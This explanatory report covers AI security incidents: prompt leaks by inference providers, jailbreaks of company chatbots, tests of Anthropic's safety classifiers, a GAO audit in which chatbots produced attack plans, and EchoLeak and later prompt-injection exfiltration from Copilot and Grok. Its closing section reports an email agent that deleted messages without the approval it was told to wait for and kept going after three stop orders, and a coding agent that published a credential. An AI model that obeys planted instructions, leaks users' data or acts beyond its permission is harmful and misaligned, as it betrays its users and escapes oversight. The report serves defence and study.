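On 22 November, OpenRouter announced in *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) that it had removed three providers, withdrawn ZDR status from 125 endpoints and notified all potentially affected customers. It withdrew the status from some of these endpoints only as a precaution, so 125 is not a count of leaks. OpenRouter is adapting Dragos's method for continuous testing and checking whether providers forward requests to third parties. Endpoints must pass validation to regain ZDR status.

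OpenRouter also said the findings showed no breach of its own systems. That may matter little to a customer whose prompts leaked after OpenRouter passed them on, particularly one who relied on the ZDR status that OpenRouter gave those endpoints. By 1 December OpenRouter had not named the three providers it removed. Dragos has not named the three that attackers broke into either, so outsiders can't tell whether they are the same companies.

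A few providers have published notices of their own. Together AI's *Security event* (2026) concerns prompts that customers sent in June and July. According to *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts* (Faisal, 2026), Together had saved samples of requests to three models for testing, which it says it was authorised to do. One of its AI coding agents then put a credential for the private store into a public code repository, and an outsider used it to download the samples. The samples included five decoys that security researchers had planted. Keeping prompts, even for a legitimate purpose, gives attackers another place to steal them from.

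Atlas Cloud, which resells MiniMax's models, told customers who had used three of them on its platform to treat any confidential information they had sent as already leaked. It asked them to search their prompts and outputs for keys, passwords and private links and to cancel whatever had been exposed. OpenRouter also lists a privacy notice from Novita about MiniMax requests and a preliminary incident report from Phala, and says that not all the affected providers have posted publicly.

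### Leaks that canaries miss

The results are a minimum estimate of leakage, because a canary reveals a theft only if someone uses the canary. Someone who steals prompts for the business plans or medical questions in them would have no need to try an AWS key, and a company could train a model on stored prompts without opening a link. A provider may therefore be leaking prompts even if none of its canaries are used.

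An operator also can't use the study to estimate how likely its own prompts are to leak. In the largest breach, the attacker took everything the team sent during a few short periods, but that is weak evidence about the same provider in other weeks. The couple of hundred keys stolen in that breach amount to about one per 10,000 prompts in the study, yet a customer who used that provider in late October had a very high chance of losing data.

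It is also unclear how far the findings apply to customers who buy directly from a large laboratory, since most concern hosts, routers and resellers, which these customers bypass. Dragos considers buying directly from the company that runs the model the least exposed option, according to anoni.net, but warns that data can still escape through a break-in or a data-sharing agreement. One large American provider was still visiting a secret link more than two months after a single request to its search service. The visits could have come from a search system routinely revisiting pages, but the provider had kept the link either way.

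Other incidents in November show that a break-in at a provider can expose people who have no dealings with it. *Fireworks AI Breach Exposes Notion AI Chat Transcripts* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that a breach at the provider Fireworks AI exposed some chats from Notion AI, the assistant in a popular note-taking product. Another provider, NEAR AI, disclosed in its *Security Incident Report* (2026) that an intruder on one of its servers could have watched requests while the server processed them, including requests in its confidential mode.

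### What an operator can do

An operator can start by finding out where its requests go. On OpenRouter, it can limit each request to zero-data-retention (ZDR) endpoints or exclude providers that may store data. The account setting that turns off training still allows providers that store prompts without training on them. Dragos advises customers to choose the providers themselves, avoid reseller marketplaces and check that a privacy setting changes where requests go. ZDR is still worth asking for, because a provider that deletes prompts leaves fewer for a later intruder to find.

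An operator can avoid involving other companies by running an open model on its own machines. anoni.net reports that the cheapest complete machine among Dragos's examples costs $6,950, and that Dragos thinks self-hosting makes sense for most teams only for their most sensitive work.

Credentials should stay out of prompts, whatever route the prompts take. The travel planner that leaked its mapping key to users would also have sent that key to every company that handled the prompt. Removing keys doesn't protect the customer's order details, which the model may need to answer a question, but the operator can send only the fields that the question requires.

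Operators can also plant canaries, as Dragos recommends, and treat any use as a security incident. If a canary were in the shop's live system prompt, its use would be hard to interpret, because a customer might have extracted it through the chat box, or the assistant might have tried the key itself. The shop could avoid both problems by sending separate test requests along each route it uses, with a different fake key in each, and giving the model no tools that could use the keys. If someone then tries one of the keys, the shop knows which route to stop using and which real credentials to replace.

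## Jailbreaks of company chatbots and tests of Anthropic's safety classifiers

Anyone who can send a message to a chatbot can attempt a jailbreak. The attempt happens in the chat itself, unlike the thefts that Dragos uncovered, which happened out of sight of the operator and its customers.

A jailbreak can defeat either the operator's rules in the system prompt or the refusals the developer trained into the model. Refusal training does little to protect the operator's rules, because most of what an operator forbids is harmless in other settings.

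### The Chevrolet dealer and DPD

In December 2023 a Chevrolet dealer in Watsonville, California, had a ChatGPT-based chatbot on its website. A visitor got it to agree to sell him a new Tahoe, a large SUV, for one dollar and to call the offer binding. He posted the exchange online, and other people came to try the chatbot. The dealer didn't sell the car at that price and took the chatbot down.

A month later, a British customer trying to trace a missing delivery got the parcel company DPD's chatbot to swear and write a poem about how useless it was. DPD switched off the AI part of the chatbot and blamed an error after a system update. If that explanation is right, some of the chatbot's rules may have stopped working before the customer used it, so this is a less clear case of jailbreaking than the dealer's.

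As far as is known, both companies were embarrassed and lost the use of a chatbot, but neither lost money on a transaction. The harm was limited because the chatbots could only produce text. With an assistant that can pay refunds, like the kitchenware shop's, the same kind of conversation could cost the operator money.

### Why safety training leaves gaps

In safety training, the developer rewards a model for refusing harmful requests and answering ordinary ones. The model learns from a finite set of examples, but people can phrase the same request in countless ways and in hundreds of languages, so some versions will be unlike anything in the training data. Developers also train models to be helpful and follow instructions, which can conflict with the training to refuse. Safety training usually leaves the dangerous knowledge in the weights, so a model that fails to recognise a harmful request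 may answer it competently.

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) tested a Claude model on jailbreak attempts about chemical weapons. With only its safety training, the model refused 14% of them. These attempts were all designed to get round that training, so the figure doesn't measure how the model handles plainly worded harmful requests.

Operators gain little by adding a line to the system prompt that tells the model to refuse dangerous requests. Training already encourages the model to refuse them, and the line relies on the same model to recognise them, so an attack that gets past the training will often get past the line too, much as attackers got past instructions to keep a prompt secret. System prompt instructions are more useful for the operator's own rules, such as forbidding the shop's assistant to write poems, because the model gets those rules only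 from the prompt.

### Training a classifier from written rules

Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic added a second kind of protection: classifiers, which are models that here sort text into harmful and harmless. One classifier checks the user's message before Claude answers, and another checks the answer as Claude writes it. An attacker therefore has to get a harmful answer out of Claude and also get both the message and the answer past the classifiers.

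The team starts from a "constitution", a list in ordinary language of permitted and restricted kinds of content. The version for chemical weapons permits explanations of high-school chemistry and the properties of household chemicals, but not of how to acquire or purify restricted chemicals. A language model without safety training then writes questions in every category, with both harmful and harmless answers. Software translates and rewords the examples, and another model produces new attacks based on known ones. The team also adds harmless text from contractors to teach the classifiers what ordinary use looks like.

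When a new danger appears, the team can edit the list and generate new training data, which is much faster than collecting real examples. The permitted categories matter as much as the restricted ones, because a classifier trained without them could learn to treat any mention of chemicals as suspect.

The classifier for answers has to work while the text is still appearing, because users expect to see a reply as the model writes it. After each token, it estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. In training, it receives a penalty for each position in the answer:

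penalty = −log(p₁) − log(p₂) − … − log(pₙ)

Here p₁ is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct verdict after the first token, p₂ after the second, and so on, and log is the natural logarithm. A probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the penalty, and a probability of 0.9 adds 0.11. The formula scores each prediction against the correct verdict on the whole answer, so the classifier does best by recognising a harmful answer early. A further term trains it to keep predicting the next token, which steadies the learning. In use, the system stops the answer as soon as the estimated probability of harm passes a set threshold, but it can't take back what the user has already seen.

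### Tests of the first version

Sharma and colleagues tested two versions, and it is easy to credit one with the other's results.

The team used the bug-bounty company HackerOne to invite 405 people, including experienced testers, to attack an early prototype. It offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on nearly all questions in a subject. Participants had to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The team estimates from usage logs that participants spent about 4,700 hours trying, with a plausible range of roughly 3,200 to 7,400. Nobody got all ten answers with even half the detail an unguarded model would give, and nobody got more than six with similar detail to that model's answers.

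One report looked like a success until the team found an error in the surrounding software. The classifier had flagged the answer, but the code that should have acted on the flag was too slow and let users receive up to 128 more tokens.

The prototype also refused far more legitimate requests than later versions. Sharma and colleagues therefore trained an improved version and ran automated tests on it, using attacks kept out of its training data. The classifiers reduced the share of attempts that the system failed to refuse from 86% to under 5%. They also raised the refusal rate on real traffic to the Claude website by 0.38 percentage points, and increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%.

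The prototype withstood thousands of hours of human attacks, and the improved version was practical to deploy. These results don't show that one system could do both, because the improved version was tested with an automated set of attacks, which doesn't adapt to the system's responses as people do.

### The 2026 version

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), also at Anthropic, tested that in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. They built a system on the 2025 design, with separate classifiers for questions and answers, and set it to refuse about 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chats. Then they paid people to try to make it answer eight questions about the same kinds of weapons. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got the system to answer more than five of the eight with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

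Participants found 13 jailbreaks, four of which drew answers to all eight questions. They reported that those four took an average of 27 hours each to discover. With its refusal rate low enough for practical use, the 2025 design was clearly easier to beat than the prototype's results had suggested.

Its main weakness was that it judged questions and answers separately, and some exchanges look harmful only when the two are read together. The team replaced the pair with one "exchange classifier", which checks each part of the answer alongside the question that prompted it. This took about 50% more computing power, so they next built a two-stage system. A small classifier checks every exchange and passes about a tenth of them to a larger one, which decides whether to block them. The small classifier can be oversensitive because flagging a legitimate exchange only leads to a second check.

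| System | Attack queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Vulnerabilities per 100,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for question and answer | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 |
| Two-stage system | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 |

The rate of vulnerabilities found per query halved, but the exchange classifier's figure is based on only two vulnerabilities. At the old rate, testers would have found about four in 226,000 queries, so finding two could easily be luck. The two newer systems together provide better evidence, since testers found seven vulnerabilities, compared with about 15 expected at the old rate. This comparison is still rough because the two-stage test used different questions and a different reward scheme.

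The exchange classifier had one vulnerability that let attackers get answers to all eight questions, and it took 100 hours to find. Nobody in the bounty programme got fully detailed answers to all eight from the two-stage system. But Cunningham and colleagues say in a footnote that expert testers outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for that system, using automated tools and substantial effort. A bounty measures what its participants can do in the time they choose to spend, and the most capable attackers may not be among them. CyberScoop, a computer security news site, has reported that Anthropic also gives US and UK government researchers access to Claude and its classifiers to look for jailbreaks.

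For the final version, the team replaced the small classifier with something cheaper still. As Claude processes each token it computes thousands of internal numbers, called activations. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁ × a₁ + w₂ × a₂ + … + wₙ × aₙ + b

probability of harm = 1 / (1 + exp(−score))

The a's are the activations, and training sets the weights w and the constant b. A score of 0 gives a probability of 50%, a score of 3 gives 95% and a score of −3 gives 5%. Claude has to compute the activations anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation.

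A single odd token can produce a high score in a harmless answer, so during training the team averages the scores over a window of several tokens. If four tokens in a row score −3, −3, 5 and −3, the third alone would give a probability of 99%, but the average of −1 gives 27%.

In the final system, a probe screens all traffic and sends anything it flags to a second stage, which combines the probe with a separate classifier. The system uses about a fortieth as much compute as the exchange classifier. If the 23.7% overhead from 2025 is a fair starting point, it adds a little under 1% to the compute needed to run the model. In more than 1,700 hours of attacks, nobody found a method that got the model to answer all eight questions in as much detail as an unguarded model would, and the system had the lowest rate of vulnerabilities of any the team tested.

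These results may not apply to Anthropic's current models. The exchange classifier and the two-stage system guarded Claude Opus 4, which is much older than Claude Fable 5.2. Cunningham and colleagues argue that a system's resistance depends much more on the classifier than on the model behind it. If so, the results are more likely to apply to newer models. But a probe works on one model's activations, so each new model needs a new probe and ideally a new round of attacks.

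### The cost of wrongful refusals

Every classifier needs a threshold, and if a developer lowers it, the system blocks more attacks but also more legitimate requests. A better classifier can block more attacks and fewer legitimate requests, as happened between 2025 and 2026, but the developer still has to choose a threshold.

A rise of 0.38 percentage points in the refusal rate means about 3,800 more refusals per million requests. When Cunningham and colleagues ran the final system on real traffic without blocking anything, it flagged 0.05%, or about 500 per million. Some of the flagged traffic may have been real attempts to get help with weapons, but if such attempts are very rare, most of the flags were false alarms, as they would be with AdvGuard on a busy service.

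The average refusal rate also doesn't show who gets refused. Most people never ask a chatbot about toxins or pathogens, so wrongful refusals probably fall mainly on chemists, nurses, safety officers and students, who may get them often. The kitchenware shop's chatbot might also wrongly refuse a few customers. For example, a customer who asks whether it is dangerous to descale a kettle after cleaning it with bleach is asking about a toxic gas, but has a good reason to ask.

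A system that refuses everything blocks every jailbreak, so any claim about blocked attacks should include the refusal rate. Cunningham and colleagues set the 2025 design and the exchange classifier to the same refusal rate before comparing them, so neither could look safer just by refusing more.

Jailbreaks also have a drawback for attackers, because they can make a model less competent. Cunningham and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4 graduate-level science questions. It got 74.2% right normally, 49% under one jailbreak and 32.3% under another. Someone without expert knowledge can't easily tell which answers are wrong. But the large gap between the two jailbreaks suggests that attackers could find others that reduce accuracy less.

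### A government audit of four chatbots

In spring 2026 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, covertly tested the four chatbots it found people used most: Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the two scenarios the auditors chose with advice from experts, a bombing meant to cause mass casualties and an attack on the electrical grid. They randomly assigned two chatbots to each scenario and labelled the results A to D, so readers can't tell which chatbot produced which plan.

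All four produced information that could help someone carry out an attack, each in under 12 hours. On every platform, GAO's prompts triggered safeguards that refused requests, removed text or suspended an account, but the auditors got around them with common techniques.

GAO checked the plans through research, site visits and interviews with experts, and concluded that they were viable. According to *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (Mascaro, 2026), the auditors also found flaws: roads in the wrong place in one case, and walls that would have blocked the view of the targets in another. GAO notes on the summary page for *Artificial Intelligence* that the information wasn't new, but the platforms assembled it within hours rather than weeks or months. How much time an attacker would save depends on what the same person could do with a search engine.

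ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) notes that the auditors tested each platform only once. One success on a platform shows that its safeguards can fail, but not how often they fail or whether they are better than another company's.

The GAO audit also didn't test the classifiers described above, even on Claude, because they cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, while GAO's scenarios involved conventional explosives, a drone and firearms. A chatbot could therefore fail the audit even if it resisted nearly every attempt to learn about nerve agents.

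One of the companies reviewed more than 300 of GAO's prompts and told the auditors that a third had received benign answers, a third refusals and a third redirections to something less harmful. But in FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026), Kevin Walsh, who directs GAO's audits of information technology, says that the auditors got the information they were after, so the safeguards didn't work. Both accounts can be accurate, because the company counted individual answers and GAO judged the finished plan, which matters more for public safety.

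All four companies told GAO they had improved their products since the tests. Google pointed out that the auditors had used earlier models, and SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, said it works to improve safety with each release. OpenAI acknowledged that work remains. Anthropic accepted that a determined tester can obtain harmful content by misrepresenting the purpose of a request. But it said it couldn't verify the findings, and it objected to the comparison between models.

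GAO has not repeated the tests on newer models, according to the pseudonymous newsletter *AI Planned An Attack. Then Leaked Your Secrets. And Solved Old-School Math* (MrComputerScience, 2026). The newsletter also reports that GAO's prepared prompts failed on all four platforms and that the chatbots produced the plans only in longer conversations, in which safeguards can weaken. The one company that suspended GAO's account reportedly did so after its chatbot had delivered the plan, so the suspension could at most prevent further attempts.

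Senator Maggie Hassan, who requested the audit, plans to hold hearings on AI risks when she takes over the Senate's homeland security committee in January 2027.

### Rare and costly, or only a matter of time

Sharma and colleagues don't promise to stop every jailbreak. They argue that someone without expertise who wants to build a weapon needs detailed, correct answers to many different questions and can't check those answers, so a single answer is of little use. If a universal jailbreak takes weeks of skilled work to find, and the developer can retrain the classifiers after learning of it, most would-be attackers will fail.

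The opposing view is that any fixed defence will eventually fail, because the attacker can keep trying. If a system blocks each attempt with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − pⁿ. A system that blocks 95% of attempts would have a 40% chance of letting at least one through in ten tries and a 92% chance in fifty. Real attempts aren't independent, so the chance is lower for an attacker who repeats a failed method and higher for one who learns from each failure.

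Anthropic largely accepts this premise. Cunningham and colleagues write that no defence is perfectly robust, and the company told GAO that it "designs safeguards on the assumption that any single protection can be defeated". It responds by using several layers of protection and continuing to change them. The remaining disagreement is mostly about whether developers can find and close gaps faster than attackers can find and share them.

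The bounty results partly support the optimists. Universal jailbreaks took an average of 27 hours to find against the 2025 design and 100 hours against the exchange classifier, and nobody found one in more than 1,700 hours against the final system. But experts broke the two-stage system, which shows how far a bounty can understate the risk. The figures also concern only a few kinds of weapon that Anthropic has worked especially hard to cover, and GAO's auditors needed less than 12 hours on other subjects.

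Classifiers also protect a model only when its developer or another careful company runs it. Anyone who downloads an open model can run it without classifiers, and an attacker who finds Claude too difficult to jailbreak may switch to a less capable model with no safeguards.

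## EchoLeak, an email that instructed Microsoft 365 Copilot

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security, an AI security startup, found that they could steal data from Microsoft 365 Copilot just by sending an email to someone who used it. Unlike a jailbreaker, they did not need access to the chat box.

Microsoft 365 Copilot works inside Word, Outlook, Teams and other Office programs. Employees ask it to summarise their recent messages or find information about a project, and it draws on their email, files and chat history to answer. People outside an organisation cannot use its Copilot, but they can add text to the material it draws on by emailing an employee.

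Aim named the flaw EchoLeak and disclosed it on 11 June 2025, after Microsoft had fixed it. The attack was an indirect prompt injection, like the planted kettle review, except that the injected text ended up alongside a company's private documents.

### How the data got out

*Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) describes the attack on behalf of the team that discovered it. The attack begins with an email that can come from any address and contains text but no malware. According to the published analyses, the email has no effect until the recipient asks Copilot a question and Copilot retrieves the email to help answer it. Adir Gruss, Aim's chief technology officer, made it sound as if the email's arrival was enough when he told Fortune that Copilot scans a user's email in the background.

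Microsoft hasn't published the details of Copilot's retrieval system. Ravia assumes for simplicity that it compares texts by meaning, as many such systems do. Software turns the question and each stored passage into lists of numbers, then measures how closely the two lists match:

similarity = (q₁ × d₁ + q₂ × d₂ + … + qₙ × dₙ) / (length of q × length of d)

Here q is the question's list and d is the passage's. The length of a list is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. Real lists have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. If the question is (4, 3), a passage at (3, 4) scores 24 / (5 × 5) = 0.96, and a passage at (−3, 4) scores 0. The application adds the highest-scoring passages to the context.

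This formula does not depend on who wrote the passage, so a stranger's email can rank as high as the company's own documents. An email on one subject is normally retrieved only for questions about that subject, but the researchers found a way to have theirs retrieved for questions on many subjects.

Once the email was in the context, the model followed the email's instructions and put the most sensitive material in the context into a web address in its answer. The program displaying the answer automatically contacted that address, as programs do when they load a picture from a website, and the request carried the stolen text to the attacker's server. At most, the employee might have noticed what looked like a broken image.

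People call EchoLeak a "zero-click" attack because the employee didn't have to open the email or click on anything. The employee did have to use Copilot. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), an academic case study based largely on Aim's findings, assumes that the victim uses it at least occasionally in normal work.

The attacker could take anything in Copilot's context at that moment, including the earlier conversation and any files retrieved for the question, but not everything the employee could open. Copilot retrieved files based on the employee's question, so an employee who asked about a planned merger would have exposed the merger documents to the attacker.

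### The barriers that failed

Microsoft had expected attacks of this kind and built several defences against them.

| Barrier | What it was meant to do |
|---|---|
| Injection classifier | Recognise planted instructions and keep them from the model |
| Link and image filter | Remove outside web addresses from Copilot's answers |
| Content security policy | Stop the page from loading images from sites that Microsoft hadn't approved |
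| Source references | Show the employee which documents an answer came from |

The first three should have prevented the theft. The source references could only have helped the employee notice it afterwards, and the attack kept the email out of them too.

If each of the first three barriers stopped nine attempts in ten and they failed independently, only one attempt in a thousand would pass all three. But an attacker can find a weakness in each barrier separately and then exploit them together. Most attempts will then succeed until someone repairs a barrier. Aim's researchers worked roughly this way. Early versions of their attack needed the employee to click a link or accept an invitation, and they kept looking until they found one that needed neither.

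The classifier's task was the most difficult because legitimate business email often contains requests to find, collect and send things, and a request meant for a model can look much like one meant for a colleague. Ravia adds that good collections of real injections are scarce, which makes such a classifier difficult to train.

The two barriers on the way out had a simpler task, because software can check a web address against a fixed list without judging what anyone meant. They failed because their rules had gaps, an ordinary software flaw that developers can fix permanently once they know about it. But when developers close a gap in the classifier, they can't be nearly as sure that another wording won't get through.

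None of the barriers limited what the model could do with private files while it was reading a stranger's email. Aim uses the term "LLM scope violation" for cases where instructions from an untrusted source lead a model to use trusted data without the user's consent. These are cases of the confused deputy, but Ravia wants a narrower name because narrow names have helped before. Programmers had long known about buffer overflows, in which a program writes past the end of its allotted memory, but they had to single out one type, the stack overflow, to develop a specific protection against it.

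Aim sells protection against scope violations, so it benefits if people accept the category. The category is still useful because it draws attention to which data the model uses and on whose authority. Software can record both, but it can't reliably detect whether an email sounds like an instruction.

### Severity, repair and victims

GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), the flaw's entry in a public vulnerability database, lists two scores on the standard ten-point severity scale. Microsoft's score is 9.3 (critical), and the score from the US government's National Vulnerability Database is 7.5 (high).

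Both agreed that an attacker could strike over the internet, without an account and without any action by the user, and both gave 3.9 points for ease of attack. Microsoft gave 4.7 points for impact and the database gave 3.6. Microsoft also judged that the attack crossed from the flawed component into resources under separate protection, and in that case the formula multiplies the total by 1.08:

Microsoft: (3.9 + 4.7) × 1.08 ≈ 9.3

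National Vulnerability Database: 3.9 + 3.6 = 7.5

Microsoft's view of the crossing seems better, because text from outside the company reached files its sender had no right to open.

Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, reports that Microsoft attempted a fix in April and found further problems in May. Reddy and Gujral date the full fix to May. Gruss put the total at five months, which he called "on the (very) high side", and said that Microsoft needed time to find the right teams and explain a new kind of flaw to them. Copilot runs on Microsoft's servers, so the company could fix it for everyone without customers installing anything. Before the fix, according to Ravia, no setting or change in behaviour would have protected users.

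Microsoft told Fortune that it had dealt with the flaw "before our customers were impacted". Its advisory said that nobody had exploited the flaw in real attacks, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*. The US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded the exploitation status as "none" three days after publication. Aim knew of no affected customers.

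These statements all rest on the absence of signs of an attack, which is weaker evidence when the attack is designed to leave few signs. Microsoft is best placed to know, because the traffic passed through its own systems and it could search its records for the same pattern, but its statement to Fortune doesn't explain how it checked. It is unlikely that someone found the flaw independently before May 2025 and used it to steal data, but nobody outside Microsoft can rule it out.

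Researchers had been using prompt injections to extract data from deployed AI products since 2023, so Reddy and Gujral go too far in calling EchoLeak the first known case. Like the earlier cases, EchoLeak was a demonstration. Ravia makes the narrower, more defensible claim that EchoLeak avoided the limits of earlier attacks, which either required the user to point the chatbot at a hostile page or file or let the attacker take only certain kinds of data.

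### The lethal trifecta

Five days after the disclosure, Simon Willison, who had coined the term "prompt injection" in 2022, published a simple test for this kind of danger. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns against combining three capabilities in one system:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any text or image that an attacker could control
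- a way to communicate with the outside world that could carry data away

An attacker who can get text into a system with all three can probably steal the private data. This kind of theft fails if any one is missing. The test doesn't require estimating how well a model resists injection, because Willison assumes that any model will sometimes follow planted instructions.

Copilot had all three. The private data was the employee's mail and files, and the untrusted content was the stranger's email. The third was a way to send data out, through the program that displayed Copilot's answers. This was easy to miss because Copilot couldn't send email by itself, according to Reddy and Gujral, so someone who checked only its list of tools might have concluded that data couldn't get out.

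Removing any of the three would have stopped the theft, but some removals would have made Copilot much less useful than others. Without access to private data, Copilot would have had nothing to leak, but it would also have lost most of its purpose. Without outside email, it couldn't have summarised a message from a customer or supplier. Microsoft's fix reportedly let organisations keep outside messages away from Copilot in certain settings, which some may find worth the loss. But strangers' text can also arrive in shared documents and web pages, so blocking email alone wouldn't keep it all out.

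Blocking the route for sending data out would have restricted Copilot's normal use the least, since Copilot rarely needs to load an image from an unknown website to answer a question about a company's files. Willison lists 14 earlier reports of similar attacks between April 2023 and February 2025, on products including ChatGPT, Google Bard, Slack and Amazon Q, and says the vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, mostly by blocking the route the data had taken.

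Such a fix blocks only the routes the developer knows about. Microsoft had two barriers on this route, and both had gaps. Willison thinks a tool could send data out in almost limitless ways, because any request to a website, or any link the user clicks, can carry information. A short list of permitted destinations is safer than a filter that looks for bad ones, as long as no permitted site forwards requests elsewhere.

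The model still obeys the email even if it has no way to send data out. An attacker who can't steal anything might still plant an email that changes the model's answer, for example so that it gives a false bank account number when the employee asks where to pay an invoice. The trifecta is a test for data theft, so a system that passes it can still mislead its user or damage files.

An operator can also keep all three capabilities but not allow them all in the same task. Copilot could summarise a stranger's email without opening any private files, then answer a question about the files without the email in its context. Reddy and Gujral similarly suggest access rules that depend on where each piece of text came from. CaMeL, a Google DeepMind design that isolates untrusted text, takes this idea much further.

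They also suggest labeling outside text and telling the model to treat it as having no authority. This is weaker than an access rule because it again depends on the model following an instruction, although Microsoft now uses such labeling as one of several layers of defense.

Willison is "deeply suspicious" of products that claim to detect 95% of attacks. Even Gruss, whose company sells such products, told Fortune that a long-term fix requires redesigning agents.

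### Copilot and Grok since EchoLeak

Researchers have kept finding ways to take data from assistants. In June 2026 Microsoft assigned a vulnerability number to SearchLeak, a flaw in the enterprise version of Copilot that could have exposed email, calendar entries and files after one click on a genuine Microsoft link. The Next Web reports that Microsoft rated it critical. Varonis, the data security company that found it, disclosed another Copilot flaw in August.

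Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) describes how clicking a prepared link could make Copilot Personal, the consumer version, send out data from the user's connected accounts. Varonis reported the flaw to Microsoft in December 2025, and Microsoft released the fixes on 18 August 2026. Ars Technica attributed the flaw to the enterprise product, but Varonis names Copilot Personal. The research also covered instructions that persist in Copilot's memory.

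In the same month, researchers at the security company Rubrik showed that a single Word document could let code escape from Copilot's sandbox, the closed environment where it runs programs, into Microsoft's cloud. *AI sandbox escape uncovered in Microsoft Copilot flaw* (Knight, 2026) reported the work from the Black Hat security conference.

In August, the security company Adversa AI disclosed that it had used a hostile web page to make Grok send out users' chats and other personal information. According to The Register's *Grok chat duped into swallowing injected instructions*, the researchers reported the attack to xAI on 3 June and followed up twice in August. xAI acknowledged the report but gave no date for a fix. The attack still worked on 20 August, when Ars Technica's *Grok exfiltrates user data when malicious instructions are encrypted* (2026) appeared.

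| Case | What the user had to do | Vendor's response | Evidence of victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Ask Copilot an ordinary question | Fixed about four months after the report | Microsoft says there were none |
| CoSnitch | Click a link | Fixed about eight months after the report | Varonis has seen none |
| Grok | Ask Grok to read a hostile page | No fix 11 weeks after the report | None reported |

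The Grok research also gives some support to Willison's test. The Register reports that the same attack didn't steal data from Google's Gemini chat, because the tool in which Gemini runs code can't reach outside websites. The injection still worked, and got Gemini to produce material that its safety filters would normally block. Grok and Gemini differ in other ways too, but the researchers gave the missing connection as the reason the theft failed.

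This is evidence against Ars Technica's conclusion that developers can only respond to prompt injection by adding guardrails that steer the model away from harmful actions. Gemini's code tool had no connection to outside websites, and that limit holds even if the steering fails. Ars Technica may still be right about its premise that language models can't solve the root cause of prompt injection.

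On 5 December 2026, *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported three similar methods known together as ReLeak. The headline refers to hackers and a campaign to steal data from victims, but security journalists use such words for researchers' demonstrations as well as for crimes, so it doesn't establish that anyone lost data.

### Evidence of criminal use

EchoLeak, CoSnitch and the Grok attack were all demonstrations by researchers. *Grok Cryptographic Context Injection Could Leak Chat History*, a summary by the security vendor Gridinsoft, describes the Grok attack as a controlled test with no reported campaign or victims. Such demonstrations show that an attack is possible, and often that it is fairly reliable, but they don't show that criminals use it.

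*Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported in August that criminals are developing tools to attack AI agents through indirect prompt injection. This suggests that they intend to carry out such attacks, but it doesn't show how many they have attempted or how many have led to theft.

The GCVE entry for EchoLeak includes a score from the Exploit Prediction Scoring System, which estimates the chance that someone will try to exploit a given flaw within the next 30 days. On 16 November 2026, EchoLeak's score was 7.2%, higher than about 94% of the flaws the system scores. This is a forecast from a statistical model, so it isn't evidence that criminals are stealing from Copilot users. Microsoft had repaired the flaw 18 months earlier, and anyone who tried the original attack would presumably fail.

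The incident records that OWASP collected for its 2026 ranking contain relatively few prompt injections. Counts of indirect injection in particular may be low partly because the thefts are hard to detect, since copying an email leaves the original in place. Varonis says that in its tests the outgoing request looked the same on the network as Copilot's other page requests, so a company's monitoring tools would have had nothing unusual to flag. A victim might learn of the theft only when someone used the stolen information, and might then blame a stolen password.

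Dragos's method could help if a company planted a few fake secrets in its employees' mailboxes. A hit would prove that somebody had read the mail, but not whether they got it through the assistant or by breaking into the account. To tell those apart, the company would also need to log the documents the assistant retrieved for each question and the outside addresses its answers caused the user's software to contact.

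## An email agent that lost its instructions to context drift

In February 2026, an AI agent began deleting email from the inbox of Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, although she had told it to wait for her approval. Unlike EchoLeak, this incident involved no attacker.

The agent was OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that people run on their own computers. According to Fortune (2026), Yue had tested it for weeks on a trial inbox before letting it work on her real one. She asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and to do nothing until she said so. Willison reproduces her posts on X, where she explains that her real inbox "was too huge and triggered compaction", and that the agent lost her instruction in the process. She told it three times from her phone to stop, but it kept issuing commands to clear out old messages, so she ran to the computer it was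 on.

Reports of the damage differ. TechBriefly (2026) puts it at more than 200 emails, Fortune says the agent deleted the entire inbox, and AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* records only an attempt to delete emails. The chat that Yue posted shows the agent's commands but not the summary that replaced its history, so the compaction explanation rests on her account. Compaction also doesn't explain why the agent continued after she told it to stop, since those orders came later and should have been in the context. The software may have held them until the agent finished a step, or the model may have received them and carried on.

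A model can drift from its instructions in at least four ways:

- The instruction disappears from the context, as Yue says hers did.
- The instruction is still there, but the model follows it only some of the time.
- The conversation gradually pulls the model into another role, such as a friend who agrees with everything.
- The company that runs the model updates it, and an unchanged prompt starts to work differently.

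### How compaction loses a rule

Suppose an agent's history has reached 150,000 tokens and the application replaces it with a 5,000-token summary. A rule like Yue's takes up about 30 tokens, or 0.6% of the summary, so it would easily fit, but it survives only if the model writing the summary includes it. The summary mainly covers what the agent needs to continue, such as which emails it has read and what it planned to do next. The agent can keep sorting email without the instruction to wait for permission, so the summary may leave it out.

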